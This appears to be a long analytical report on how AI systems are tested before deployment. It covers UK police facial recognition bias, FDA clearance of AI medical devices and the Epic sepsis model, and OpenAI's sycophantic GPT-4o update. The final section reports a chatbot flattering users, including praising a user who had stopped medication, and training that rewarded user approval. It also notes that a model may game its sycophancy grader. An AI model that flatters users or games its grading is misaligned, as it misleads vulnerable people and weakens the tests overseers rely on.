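At a match threshold of 0.80, false matches were 100 times as common for Asian subjects as for white subjects, and nearly 140 times as common for Black subjects. Almost all of the excess for Black subjects was among women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. The true ratios could be much smaller or larger, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as the rate itself and probably reflects a single false match. That a difference exists is not in doubt, because chance would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tests.

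The ratio between two groups' false match rates is also a poor guide to which setting does the most harm. At the 0.70 setting, false matches are only about four times as common for Black subjects as for white ones, yet half of all searches for Black people who are not in the database return someone else's photograph. The harm falls on the person in that photograph, who may become a suspect.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

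Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council's documents record that the share of searches producing a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and within weeks the council lowered the threshold again.

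Those two percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so they are not enough to judge whether lowering the threshold was a good decision. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and only about 7% of the correct ones. If real searches worked the same way, most of the missing leads pointed to the wrong people, and the forces had lost little of value.

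But real searches differ from the test in two ways. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas an image from a security camera may be so poor that even a correct match gets a low score. A higher threshold would then lose many real suspects. However, the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory's rule of thumb is that while false matches are rare, they increase in proportion to the number of photographs. The police could have settled the question by checking a few hundred of the matches lost at the higher threshold to see how many had identified the right person.

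The council's lead for the database said the decision was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, DESIblitz reported. This is a serious argument for accepting a known risk, since a missed match may leave a violent offender free. The chiefs had the test result and chose to continue, so this was not a case of strategic ignorance or of inferring safety from a lack of evidence.

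People outside the police and the Home Office could not judge that choice, because they did not know about it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, which regulates data protection, said it was disappointed to have learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. For more than a year, outsiders would have been wrong to take the lack of bad news as a good sign.

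The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. It said the software was more likely to incorrectly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, rates that high correspond to thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the bias is plain. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

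The Home Office's main defence was that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer then does the same, and police must look for other evidence before they act on a match. The defence again relied on people to catch the software's errors. Their checks could not excuse the years without a test, but they might well have prevented much of the harm, depending on how many false matches the officers caught. The department had also bought a new algorithm, and the police had reissued their training and guidance.

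### Essex relies on another product's test

Essex Police used live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight. In its equality assessment, the force said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above, the level at which false alerts were equally common in all groups. As Computer Weekly reported, the figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software, which Essex did not use.

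A score of 0.6 means different things in different products, and the laboratory warns against comparing thresholds between them. Essex set the threshold in Corsight's software to 55 on that product's own scale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) found that the force had done no "formal or detailed" testing.

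Essex Police had by then commissioned two studies. For the first, the University of Cambridge had paid actors walk past the cameras. At threshold 55 the software recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist and very rarely flagged the wrong person, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. The harm here is different from a false match, because it makes wanted Black people more likely to be caught than other wanted people who walk past the same camera. Essex last used the system on 26 August 2025 and later said it had stopped because of this possible bias, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

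The second study was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used footage from 2022 of the laboratory's 401 volunteers walking repeatedly past police cameras, wearing barcoded badges so that testers could log each pass. Corsight's software recognised 94% of the Black men and 86% of the white men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

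Essex Police described the first study as indicating a potential bias and the second as suggesting there was none. Altman and Bland warned doctors against this mistake of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. The difference in the second study could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the significant difference in the first, so together they make it more likely that the software recognises Black men more readily. Measured accuracy also varied widely, from 50.7% in one test to 89% in the other at the same threshold. Results from one set of streets and cameras may not hold in another.

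The laboratory's result on false alerts is even weaker evidence of equal treatment. At threshold 55, with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers set off a false alert, two of them Black and one Asian. Three volunteers picked at random would all have been non-white about one time in five, so three false alerts were too few to reveal a statistically significant bias, even if the software never wrongly flagged a white person. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 50, the differences between groups became statistically significant.

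The laboratory nevertheless classed the software as equitable at 55, because its criteria allow any difference that is not statistically significant. A smaller test is easier to pass under this rule. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, there would probably have been no false alerts, and the software would still have passed.

A better argument for the setting is that false alerts were rare for everybody. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory put the rate at about one in 5,700 passers-by, well below the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests. With a watchlist of 1,800, it was one in 57,000. Big Brother Watch (2026) counts 2.5 million people scanned in Essex before the pause, which at the lower rate would mean about 44 false alerts. Even if all 44 were for Black or Asian people, they would do much less harm than a system that wrongly flagged one person in a hundred. The force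 has since revised its procedures and says it is confident that it can start again.

### Do officers catch the mistakes?

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes because a retrospective facial recognition search wrongly linked him to the suspect. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before arresting him, and acknowledged in writing that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology.

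The police chiefs' documents recorded that, two months earlier, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The reliability of those reports depended on whether a force would notice a wrongful arrest, trace it to a search and report it. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary how her department kept track of such arrests and how many there had been (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026).

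The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, looked into this at the Home Secretary's request and published its findings in November 2026. It "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. To establish that, inspectors would have needed to know which searches led to arrests, which arrests were mistakes, and the ethnicity of the people involved. Forces often lacked the information even to judge how effectively they were using the technology.

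Police are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number and ten had audited more, while 22 sent in an incomplete return or none. Because the audit records are so incomplete, the inspectorate's finding is very weak evidence that the bias did no harm.

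The inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, and that in a small number of cases their reliance on the software led to inappropriate action. A match is not evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office survey thought it was or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, although the Home Office had pointed to training as a safeguard. The inspectors also found photographs that the police should already have deleted, so some people who should not have been in the database were at risk of a false match.

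The benefits were poorly measured too. Forces could not clearly show that retrospective searching had improved their performance. It plausibly solves crimes, and HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls it a valuable tool when police use it properly. When the police chiefs lowered the threshold in 2024, they were weighing solved crimes against wrongful suspicions without a count of either.

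### The planned law

In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a law requiring police to show, with evidence from independent testing, that their facial recognition does not discriminate by age, gender or race. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that a new regulator could pause deployments. This power would fill a gap left by the Bridges ruling. At present, if a force doesn't test its software, somebody may have to take the force to court, and it can keep using the software during the case.

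The government has not specified what further checks it will require, and a non-significant result should not be enough to pass them. The settings police are allowed to use also matter. The Home Office plans to offer forces new software for retrospective searches in 2027. A minister told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias", but the Home Office now describes it as free of bias. The committee asked whether police would have to keep to those settings. The law could require them to do so, and require testers to report how large a difference between groups each test could have missed.

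## Medical AI devices in the United States

In 1976, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review new medical devices before they are sold. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, 78% of them in radiology. The FDA authorised nearly all the AI devices because their makers showed that each resembled an earlier device.

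### Clearance by resemblance

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Devices in the riskiest class normally need *premarket approval*, the most demanding route. Most AI devices are in the middle class and take a lighter route called *510(k)*, after a section of the law. Strictly, "FDA clearance" means clearance through 510(k). Of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, 877 had come through 510(k) and only two through premarket approval, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). Another 22 had come through *De Novo*, a route for new kinds of device with no existing equivalent.

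A company using 510(k) must choose a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market, and show that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. It sends the FDA a comparison of the two devices, with supporting test results. For software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, those results might come from a few hundred stored images. The FDA usually decides within about 90 days, and if it clears the device, the company can start selling at once without having to try it on patients first.

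According to the FDA's *Find a Predicate Device*, a predicate can be a device that was itself found equivalent to an older one, or a device sold before 28 May 1976, when the law changed. Small losses in performance can therefore add up from one device to the next. Suppose the first device finds 90% of tumours in a proper trial, and each successor is 3 percentage points worse than the one before. The fifth successor would find 75%. Each comparison could easily miss the loss, because the margin of error on 150 scans with tumours is about five points.

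A chain can also begin with a device from which we can learn little about the new one. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI, according to Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Windecker and colleagues note that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

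A new device's resemblance to an older one is evidence of its safety when the older device has a good record, just as the old contrast agent's measured rate of serious reactions was evidence about the new agent. But if nobody measured how often the older device harmed patients, showing that the new one is equivalent leaves the harm from both unmeasured.

### What the public summaries leave out

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it clears. Lin and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023. They found no study design in 46.7% of them, no results of a safety assessment in 71.8%, and no assessment of bias, such as separate results for women or older patients, in 91.3%. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had data on patient outcomes, such as survival. Among the summaries that gave the number of people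 studied, the median was 300.

A company may have sent the FDA safety tests that the summary omits, so these figures do not show that 71.8% of the devices went without a safety assessment. Lin and colleagues expect the summaries to contain most of the safety data, but they could not check this. A hospital deciding what to buy also can't tell from a summary with no safety results whether the company found no harm, found some, or did not test for it.

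Windecker and colleagues have firmer evidence that tests were missing. In 218 of the 903 submissions they examined (24.1%), the company stated that it had done no clinical study of the device's performance. In another 180, the company did not say whether it had done one. Companies reported a study in the remaining 505, but only 12 of those studies could be identified as randomised trials.

Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones and found that the share with a reported assessment of demographic bias had risen from 2.5% to 19.3%, while the share with reported safety results had fallen from 36.8% to 13.4%.

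Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by the end of 2025 to registered trials. Three of these had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The count of 34 is probably too low, because they found the trials through links on FDA pages and automated searches, which could easily miss a study run by a hospital abroad. Many of the devices do something modest, such as measuring an organ on a scan, and a test of accuracy may be enough for those. A cancer detector needs more than an accuracy test, because it could find more tumours without saving anyone if the extra tumours would never have caused trouble.

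### What recalls can show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used recalls to test whether skipping clinical studies lets bad devices through. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices in the study. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general, which suggests that the review misses faults that show up quickly in use.

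Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, using the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. The raw figures point the same way:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Both teams worked from the FDA's list and studied mostly the same devices, so their findings do not independently confirm each other. The link between missing studies and recalls may also reflect the type of device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner can have a faulty lock or a weak battery, which no clinical study of its AI would have prevented. If scanner makers are also less likely to run such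 studies, missing studies and recalls will occur together even if neither causes the other.

Ren and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not. After adjustment, devices with missing information were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). The data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk of recall to one more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues still count this as an association because they had decided that an 80% probability of a higher risk would be enough.

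However, the study may have adjusted for too much, because its model also controlled for malfunction reports and safety notices. If a poorly tested device malfunctions, its maker may issue a notice and then recall it, so comparing only devices with similar notices hides part of the effect of poor testing. Clinical studies plausibly prevent some recalls, but these data can't show how many.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm to patients. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, three-quarters of them for software problems such as lost scans, wrong doses, or one patient's images appearing under another's name. Hospital staff can notice faults like these, but it is much harder to notice that an algorithm misses slightly too many tumours. Only one of the 40 devices is listed as having software with low sensitivity, meaning it missed too many cases.

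A recall requires somebody to find a fault and a company to act on it, so a device with no recalls may be good or may have few users. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may be pushing these companies to launch too quickly. But large companies probably also sell more units, which gives their customers more chances to find a fault.

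### Few reports of injury

The FDA also keeps a database of malfunctions and injuries, called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report to it, but doctors don't have to. Lin and colleagues found reports about only 36 of the 691 devices they studied. Those 489 reports included 30 injuries and one death.

This rate is lower than for other 510(k) devices, such as surgical equipment and implants. Part of the difference may be real, since software can't break inside a patient's body, but part may be because harms from software are harder to recognise and report. For example, the software might miss a tumour and the radiologist might agree with it, so that the cancer is found only a year later by another doctor. For the error to be reported, someone must then go back to the old scan, see that the tumour was visible, learn that AI had helped to read it, and decide that this counts as a device problem.

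Suppose that a device causes 50 extra missed tumours a year and that one in 1,000 such misses leads to a report. The chance of no reports in a year is then 95%. If we initially thought there was a 10% chance that the device was this bad, a year without reports should lower our estimate only to about 9.5%.

Lin and colleagues want researchers and regulators to agree on what counts as an AI-related injury, and to monitor patients' electronic records instead of waiting for complaints. Such monitoring would help a great deal with missed diagnoses, because the later diagnosis is usually already in the records.

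### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors often recognise it late, so an early alarm could save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released software that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic had tested the model and reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the curve of 0.63.

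The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At those rates, 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis would produce about 180 alerts, of which about 22 would be correct. The other 48 cases would get no alert. A patient without an alert would still have nearly a 6% chance of sepsis, only slightly below the 7% for all patients, so a doctor would have been wrong to be reassured by the lack of an alert.

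Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of each from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotics as an input, it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors had already begun to treat, when an alarm is no longer much use. Epic's test had little chance of revealing the failure that mattered, which was missing patients whom the doctors had missed too.

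The Michigan team used records that the hospital already held, and any large hospital could have done the same before switching on the alerts. Many instead relied on the developer's figure, much as Essex Police relied on a threshold from another company's software.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital can now tune the model on its own past patients, and it uses a more standard definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It stayed nearly as high when they counted only warnings that came before a clinician had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

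Even so, most alerts are false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases if it used Emory's setting. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour for patients with no blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. The study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

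By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version of Epic's model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Epic and its customers had improved the model considerably, but hospitals had again adopted it widely before any outside test across several health systems had appeared.

### Software the FDA leaves alone

In September 2022 the FDA issued guidance under which AI tools that warn of sepsis count as devices, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). By then hospitals had been using the first version of Epic's sepsis tool for years. Much other software that advises doctors is not a device, because Congress exempted it in 2016.

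The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions software must meet to qualify for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. And the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

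The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

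The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still technically a device. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, and software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the prediction. Sepsis alarms also remain regulated devices.

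Exempting this software is sensible if doctors can catch its errors. They can often see that a recommended antibiotic is wrong for the patient in front of them, but they can't tell from one patient that a risk score is too low for women in general. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies and any groups in which the software is untested. This would help, but the guidance is not binding, and the agency will not normally review the validation studies before the software is sold. Exempt software is also absent from the FDA's list of authorised devices, so the studies of recalls and missing evidence do not cover it.

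### The case for lighter review

In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro reports that about 98% of the medical devices that need FDA review before sale go through 510(k), and considers it the right approach for most devices. It would be unreasonable to require a randomised trial for every program that measures a heart chamber and shows the result to a cardiologist, because errors there are usually small and easy to correct. Software also changes quickly, so a trial lasting several years may end up testing a version that nobody uses any more.

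Delaying the clearance of a device can also do harm. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. If a sepsis alarm works, keeping it out of hospitals for three years will lead to avoidable deaths. This is a good argument for accepting some unmeasured risk, provided that somebody measures it soon afterwards. At present, the main ways of measuring it are recalls and injury reports, which are bad at detecting missed diagnoses.

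For a device that will affect millions of people, a large trial can be worth the wait. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the usual way, by two radiologists, or with the help of AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. In interim results, this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The danger was that a single radiologist might miss more cancers.

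Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, including those the screening had missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more).

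The researchers set a limit in advance, unlike in the British test that rated facial recognition software as equitable because its differences were not statistically significant. They would consider AI acceptable if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in these cancers, and they did. They did not show that AI reduced these cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and its results may not apply to another company's software or to a country that screens differently.

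An American company has little reason to pay for a trial like this. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward clearance and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown they help patients. A company that runs no test can go on selling, as it could under the old American law on chemicals. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Patients would still get new devices quickly, but companies would have to find out how well their devices worked to keep selling them.

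## ChatGPT's flattering update and the effects of chatbots on users

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but OpenAI could change it without asking any regulator. On 24 and 25 April, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Before launch, the company had checked the update in four ways, none of which measured sycophancy.

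### The checks before launch

The table follows the company's own account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Check | What it could detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Poor answers to stored prompts on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert staff | Anything a tester noticed while talking to the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
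| Safety tests | Help for malicious users, and bad answers about suicide or health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test, in which a few users try the new version | Changes in users' ratings, preferences and habits | Users liked it |

Offline tests detect only failures that somebody has written a test for. OpenAI's published rules prohibited sycophancy in its models, but nobody had added a sycophancy test to the launch process. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model was flattering a lonely person.

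One simple sycophancy test is to ask a model the same factual question twice, with the user leaning towards a different answer each time, and count how often the model follows the user. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two sets of test questions that anyone can use.

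Testing the model with factual questions might still not have revealed the update's worst responses. Georgetown Law describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. To catch that before launch, someone would have had to think of testing how the model responds to people who may be psychotic.

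### A test that favoured flattery

During training, a model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several *reward signals*, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to be agreed with, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

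OpenAI then judged the new version in an A/B test, partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well whether or not this was good for them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to come back every day.

Suppose 10% of updates are sycophantic, and users prefer the new version in 80% of those cases but only 50% of the others. Out of 1,000 updates, 80 sycophantic ones and 450 others would do well in the A/B test, so an update that does well has a 15% chance of being sycophantic, up from 10% before the test. A good test result should therefore have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy.

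The testers' unease could have been much better evidence. A vague complaint can be strong evidence if the people who make it seldom complain about good models. Suppose testers feel that 60% of sycophantic updates are slightly off, but only 15% of other updates. Their complaint would then raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 15% to 42%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI could estimate the real ones from what its testers thought of earlier updates.

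### The decision to launch

OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If that is right, some people at OpenAI knew what was probably wrong with the model and lacked only a measurement of how bad it was.

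OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. That is easier to see in hindsight, since some tester will probably dislike almost any change in a chatbot's personality, and a company that stopped every time would never release anything. But waiting would have done users very little harm, because they already had a working version of ChatGPT and would have waited only a week or two for a somewhat better one. A patient in Utah who cannot get a renewal, by contrast, may run out of pills.

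Users began complaining about the flattery almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about a day, to a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then written that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, were too sycophantic.

The complaints came from people who could see that the model was flattering them. Complaints are a good way to detect irritating flattery but a poor way to detect delusions, because someone whom ChatGPT has convinced that he is a prophet has no reason to complain. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

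### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B test results looked good.

OpenAI was testing for sycophancy by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and the reasons for release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the new default model a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If it graded the tests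 the same way, the model may partly have learned to give answers that the grader scored well, much as GPT-4o had learned to give answers that earned a thumbs-up from users.

GPT-5 launched without a standard test for emotional dependence on the chatbot, or for its replies to people with signs of psychosis. The system card called such problems hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. By late October OpenAI had tests for both and had run them on the August version as well as a new one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often each version avoided a reply that broke the company's rules:

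| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August version did far worse in the two areas where OpenAI had no test at launch. Part of the gap arose because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the model's 73% failure rate on the mental health test is not its failure rate in ordinary conversations with people in a mental health crisis. But the scores rose a great deal within two months, which suggests that much of the problem was fixable once OpenAI could measure it.

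There was still a good argument for releasing GPT-5 in August. It replaced GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic, so a delay would have left people talking to the worse model for longer. The case for releasing GPT-5.1 Instant in November is harder to make. It did slightly worse than the October version on both of the new tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The A/B test also showed more emotional reliance, although with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway, disclosed the results and said it would investigate further.

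That does not clearly break the promise, because OpenAI had not said it would block every model that did slightly worse on something, and GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version. But the company was under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

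Outsiders cannot check much of this. System cards describe the models a company releases, so they are a poor guide to how often it withholds one. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, the software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what the new tests contain.

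OpenAI has continued to test for these harms. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports six kinds of test for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. The model did better than its predecessor on all six. As before, the tests use difficult cases and do not measure how often failures happen in normal use.

### The trial that came before the update

OpenAI had studied emotional reliance with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the results came out a month before the update. OpenAI did not use them in its launch decision because this research was not yet part of the launch process.

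Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content without anyone reading them. Most of the users they tracked showed little or no emotional content, even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. A small group accounted for much of it, and a few people had it in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 respondents, a minority said they considered ChatGPT a friend.

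The researchers then ran a randomised trial in which they asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 recruits, 981 completed it. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. The MIT team published the full results separately in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), and remarked that there were few benchmarks for the harms of long-term chatbot use.

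Results for the different voices and topics were mixed. The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT most socialised less by the end of the month, depended on it more emotionally and showed more signs of problematic use. This does not show that heavy use caused these changes, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, and people who socialised less at the start tended to use it more. The correlation between time spent on ChatGPT and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.217, so differences in use account for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

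On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT caused the change. The trial was also far too small to detect rare crises. Even if none of the 981 participants had suffered one, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at 0.3%, or 1.5 million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

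Phang and colleagues gave OpenAI's product managers a useful warning that an average across all users may hide harm to a small group, and the A/B test relied on such averages. OpenAI deserves some credit for funding the study and publishing the results, which a company determined not to know would probably not have done. Its mistake was to launch updates without using what its own researchers had learned.

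### Counting people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in any given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so these shares correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

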